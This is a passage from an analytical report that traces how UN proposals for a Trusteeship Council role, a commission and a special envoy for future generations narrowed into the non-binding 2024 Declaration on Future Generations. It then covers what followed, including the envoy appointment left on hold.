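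His evidence for this is thin. The footnote cites Malta's 1995 request, the Assembly's resolution of that year and the 1996 replies, but nothing from 2021 or 2022. An annex mentions "reservations expressed by several delegations" in connection with the consultations of February and March 2022, but does not name the delegations or explain their reservations. Pakistan may well have been one of them, given what Akram had said a few months earlier.

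A single permanent member could have blocked an amendment, and even a resolution would have needed broad agreement, so objections from several delegations could matter in a membership of 193. Guterres also had little reason to press for the Council if governments would accept a forum under another name. He did not wait for the High-level Advisory Board, which he had earlier suggested could consider the Council. The board reported in April 2023, a month after the brief appeared.

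In place of the Council, Guterres recommended that governments seriously consider a commission on future generations. It would be a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly, report to it and have no power to make decisions. The Council he described in 2021 would also have been limited to deliberation and advice. The commission would lack the Council's standing as a principal organ, but governments could create it without amending the Charter or giving control of it to the five permanent members of the Security Council.

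Guterres suggested five functions for the commission. Two of them were to advise governments on how to apply the principles of the declaration, and to receive assessments, from the envoy and others, of how decisions were likely to affect future generations. The first depended on a declaration that governments had not yet agreed on, and the second on an envoy Guterres had not yet appointed, although he said he intended to.

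The commission would also let governments compare what had worked at home, and bring them together with the growing number of national and regional bodies for future generations, as well as businesses, campaigners and local authorities. It was also meant to ensure that everyone with a stake could take part, especially children and young people, whom Guterres called the decision-makers with "the greatest affinity for future generations". Elsewhere in the brief, he said that young people are not future generations and should not have to speak for them. A commission that relied on young participants to represent future generations could easily blur that distinction.

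Its remaining task was to spread "future-proofing", which Guterres defined as making institutions and policies better at protecting humanity's long-term survival by considering future generations and addressing extreme risks. This part of the plan is closest to longtermism, and a footnote cites the Simon Institute's work on the concept.

These five functions would make the commission a different institution from the Council Guterres proposed in 2021. The Council was to act on behalf of succeeding generations and advise on the global commons. The commission would mainly help governments carry out their own promises, while the envoy spoke for future people. None of the commission's functions mentions the commons. Guterres left the commission's size and the choice of its members open. He also acknowledged alternatives as weak as a recurring item on an existing body's agenda, but warned that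 anything less than a standing forum risked repeating the pattern of strong rhetoric without the means to act on it.

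## The 2024 agreements and what followed

The Pact for the Future and the attached Declaration on Future Generations, which governments negotiated for the Summit of the Future, were the obvious places to create Guterres's commission. Even the first drafts included neither the commission nor a repurposed Trusteeship Council.

### From an annual forum to a single meeting

The General Assembly had decided in September 2022 that governments would agree the Pact by consensus before the summit, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summit of the Future* (2024). A few determined governments could therefore hold up any clause they disliked.

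The ambassadors of Germany and Namibia led the talks on the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024). Their first version, the zero draft, came out on 26 January. Its long chapter on reforming global governance covers the Security Council, the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and the Peacebuilding Commission, but leaves out the Trusteeship Council. The revision that the United Nations issued on 14 May also leaves it out. The revision calls outer space a global common but assigns its governance to an existing committee, and it leaves questions about environmental governance to the existing UN Environment Assembly. Malta had once wanted the Trusteeship Council to coordinate these subjects.

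Ambassador Brian Wallace of Jamaica and Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands led the talks on the Declaration. They based their zero draft of 26 March on suggestions governments sent in February, according to IISD's *Declaration on Future Generations Zero Draft, Process Roadmap Available* (2024). The draft did not include a commission, which suggests that few governments had asked for one, but doesn't prove that they discussed the idea and rejected it.

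Paragraph 36 of the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) offered four options, joined by "and/or" so that governments could choose any or all of them. Governments could encourage the Secretary-General to appoint a Special Envoy, set up an annual forum or high-level meeting, put future generations on the General Assembly's agenda, or ask for an annual report. The forum came closest to what Guterres had recommended. It would apparently have met every year and reviewed the Declaration every five years, but the draft gave it no members or staff of its own.

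The United Nations' *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations*, which the negotiators circulated at the end of May, kept all four options. In June, Lena Winzer of the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations asked the negotiators to adopt all four. Her *Feedback on the Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (Winzer, 2024) particularly welcomed the paragraph containing the options.

The second revision appeared on 2 July, according to Surasky's *The Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). Governments would now "request" an envoy instead of encouraging Guterres to appoint one. But the United Nations' *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* replaced the annual forum with a high-level meeting every five years. That month's talks were scheduled for the Trusteeship Council Chamber, the room built for the Council's meetings (United Nations, 2024).

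The third revision made much deeper cuts. In the United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*, governments only "take note" of the proposal for an envoy. The revision replaced the five-yearly meeting with a single meeting, replaced the periodic report with a single report for that meeting, and removed the agenda item. Governments did not agree even to a recurring agenda item, which Guterres had mentioned in 2023 as a weak alternative to the commission.

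Other wording also became more cautious. The zero draft referred to the "rights" of future generations to thrive, the first revision to their "ability" and the second to their "opportunity". "Future-proof", a term close to the one Guterres had used for part of the commission's work, was removed in July. The first revision mentioned the "common heritage of mankind", the concept behind Malta's plan for the Council, though only in a clause about culture, and the second revision dropped it.

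Wallace and Brandt put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. According to Surasky's *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), "some delegations and one group" objected to several paragraphs. The negotiators sent out a new version on 9 September. The adopted Declaration keeps the third revision's clauses on the envoy, the meeting and the report unchanged, but omits a phrase about "seeking a safer world without nuclear weapons".

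### The vote on 22 September 2024

Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact, with Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors. Russia complained that the negotiations had lacked transparency, and it wanted the text to stress that the UN is a body of governments and must not interfere in their internal affairs.

Congo, speaking for the African Group, asked the Assembly to take no action on the amendment, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. One passage in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily report describes this as a vote on the amendment itself, but the same report later refers to a motion to take no action, as does the Bulletin's final summary. The Assembly therefore never voted on the amendment's content. It then adopted the Pact together with the Declaration and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology.

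The vote is poor evidence of what governments thought about representing future generations. Russia objected to the Pact as a whole and to how governments had negotiated it, and the Bulletin's reports of the summit record no reservation specifically about the Declaration.

### What governments promised

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist". This definition excludes today's young people and sets no limit on how far ahead governments should look. But the Declaration contains nothing on human extinction, the danger that matters most to longtermists.

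The Declaration on Future Generations consists of ten principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions. Many of the commitments, including those on education, migration, gender equality and the return of cultural property, concern people already alive. The preamble calls investment in peace, development and human rights the "most effective way" to protect future generations. The Group of 77 had made a similar argument in 2022.

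The Declaration's actions deal more directly with the long term. Governments said they would use foresight, meaning the systematic study of possible futures, and promote assessments of how policies may affect later generations. They also promised to coordinate this work across ministries and to prepare better for global shocks. The UN is to help states that ask. These promises are political, so no court can enforce them, and the Declaration leaves each government to apply them within its own constitution.

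Governments only took note of Guterres's proposal to appoint an envoy for future generations. In UN usage, taking note is neither approval nor disapproval, as the General Assembly confirmed in a 2001 decision. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* nevertheless reported that the Declaration "recommended" an appointment. Guterres could still choose an envoy, but because governments had only taken note, he could not cite a request from them when he asked them to pay for the post.

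The envoy's role had also narrowed. In 2021 Guterres wanted the envoy to represent people born over the coming century, but under the 2024 wording the envoy helps governments carry out a declaration.

Governments decided to hold a high-level meeting of the General Assembly to review the Declaration "during the eighty-third session", which runs from September 2028 to September 2029. They did not set a date within that session or schedule any later meeting.

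Governments were more willing to support an institution for digital technology than one for future generations. In the compact adopted the same day, they asked Guterres for a detailed proposal for a new office, including its staffing and resources. The office would take over the activities and budget of his existing technology envoy, so governments were partly making that role permanent, whereas no such office existed for future generations.

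### The three arrangements compared

| | Repurposed Council (2021) | Commission (2023) | Outcome (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Existing principal organ, probably needing a Charter amendment | New subsidiary organ of the General Assembly | Non-binding declaration, with no new body |
| Who takes part | Five permanent members of the Security Council unless the Charter changes; role of scientists, campaigners and businesses undefined | Governments, number undecided, with national bodies for future generations, businesses, campaigners and others | All 193 member states, at an "inclusive" meeting |
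| Who speaks for the unborn | The Council, possibly with the envoy | Mainly the envoy | Nobody, unless the Secretary-General appoints an envoy |
| Meets regularly? | Not specified | Yes, as a standing forum; frequency not specified | No, one meeting in 2028–29 |
| What it can issue | Advice | Advice to governments and reports to the Assembly | A review of progress, informed by one report from the Secretary-General |

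Nuclear waste is a useful test of how much these differences matter. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for more than 100,000 years. A government might have to choose between burying it permanently in deep rock, as Finland has chosen to do, and keeping it in surface stores for another century. Burial spares later generations the cost of guarding the waste but makes it hard to retrieve if they discover a better treatment. Surface storage keeps the waste easy to retrieve, but later generations have to pay to guard it, and a future government might neglect the stores.

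The Council could have heard from scientists and local people and then published advice on behalf of those who will live near the site. Guterres did not propose giving it the old Council's supervisory tools, such as petitions and visiting missions. The five permanent members all have large stocks of radioactive waste, and any three of them could have blocked advice they found inconvenient. The Council would have had a firmer basis for discussing a plan to bury waste under the seabed in international waters, since its remit was to include the global commons.

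The commission could have compared how different countries chose their sites. It might also have received the envoy's assessment of how each option would affect later generations, and advised governments on how to apply the Declaration when choosing. It could not have overruled a government, which would probably have resisted discussion of its own site and preferred general guidance.

Under the 2024 Declaration, the government has promised to use foresight and may ask the UN for help. The Secretary-General could discuss nuclear waste in the report for the Declaration's review, and other governments could raise it at the review meeting. But nobody at the UN has the job of asking what the decision would mean for people living 10,000 years from now.

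In this case an existing treaty is more demanding than any of the three arrangements. The Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, in force since 2001, requires its parties to aim to avoid placing undue burdens on future generations, and they review one another's national reports about every three years. This gives some support to Pakistan's 2021 complaint about duplication. A general body would have had more to add on questions that no single treaty covers, such as whether avoiding carbon emissions through nuclear power justifies the waste it produces.

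### The envoy on hold

At first an appointment seemed close. On 7 October 2024 Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, announced at a conference in Hamburg that Guterres would establish an envoy, according to the World Federalist Movement-Institute for Global Policy's *One big step closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations*. Tilbury (2026), a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, recalls in the review *Future Generations in Global Governance* that Ryder expected an appointment "in the coming weeks". In November the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) discussed candidates.

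Guterres had not appointed an envoy when Tilbury published her review in August 2026. She writes that in June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post, and that the proposed UN budget for 2026 did not include it. The only milestone for the envoy in the UN's online tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, was to have terms of reference and budget proposals ready, and it is marked "completed". The tracker lists the appointment itself as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and reforms, pending decisions by member states.

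The main reform is the UN80 initiative, which Guterres launched in 2025, the UN's eightieth year. It includes proposals to cut administrative costs, review the tasks governments have given the UN, and reorganise its structure, according to United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*. A working group led by Jamaica and New Zealand then studied how the UN creates and reviews those tasks, and in March 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject. Tilbury reports that the appointment remains blocked despite these efforts.

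A larger institution seems even less likely. Governments would not fund one envoy, and a commission would need meetings, interpreters and a secretariat. Reviving the Trusteeship Council would also require staff and a budget, even though the Council already exists. It costs almost nothing now because it has almost no work to do.

Supporters of the envoy reply that a period of cuts is when the UN most needs someone to think about the long term. SOIF, an organisation that promotes long-term planning in government, suggests paying for the post with donations. Its paper *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* describes an envoy who would help member states apply the Declaration, connect it to other UN negotiations and promote it inside the UN. Private money might bypass the budget committee, but it could also revive Akram's 2021 concern about the influence of well-funded groups from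 rich countries, especially if donors were expected to keep paying the envoy's salary.

### Carrying out the Declaration

Work on the Declaration has continued without an envoy. Guterres's office is to set up a network of officials responsible for future generations across UN agencies, and it planned a first meeting for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a Group of Friends, a loose coalition of governments that presses others to keep their promises. In July 2026 the president of the General Assembly held an informal meeting on progress with the whole Pact. Tilbury thinks such routine work may prove as important as an envoy, but says it is not yet clear whether these arrangements are strong enough.

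Outside the UN, SOIF's *Why a UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait* points to a futures caucus in Kenya's Senate and public debates in Norway about how to use the country's wealth. Both fit the Declaration's aims but may well have happened without it.

The most substantial example is the European Commission's Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, adopted in March 2026 and presented as a contribution to the Pact. The Commission promises to use foresight and impact assessments in policymaking, build an index of fairness between generations, and report on progress in early 2028, ahead of the UN review. The Commission's president had announced a commissioner's portfolio for the issue a few days before the summit, so the connection to the Declaration is looser than Tilbury suggests in contrasting the EU with the slow-moving UN and crediting it with turning the Declaration into a strategy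 and a named commissioner. Much of the strategy concerns people already alive, including measures on housing, jobs and health care and a "Youth Check" on major proposals. It may help future generations indirectly, but it does not give them a representative.

### The Charter and the next Secretary-General

The Trusteeship Council's status has not changed, and only a Charter amendment could abolish or replace it. Some reformers want a general conference to review the Charter, which Article 109 allows if two thirds of the General Assembly's members and any nine members of the Security Council agree. An article in PassBlue (2024), an outlet that covers the UN, urged governments to include in the Pact a call for such a conference, as the High-level Advisory Board had recommended. The May revision of the Pact did not include such a call.

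A conference would let governments consider the Trusteeship Council alongside wider changes, as Lesotho suggested in 1996, but its proposals would need the same ratifications as any other amendment. It would also tie the Council's future to the dispute over Security Council seats, making a quick decision on this minor question unlikely.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and on 4 December ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth informal poll with eleven votes in favour, but two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, each of which can veto a candidate. No successor can therefore take a position yet on the Trusteeship Council or the envoy. The next secretary-general will have to decide whether to pursue the envoy's appointment,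 and must also report to governments on the Declaration in time for the review.
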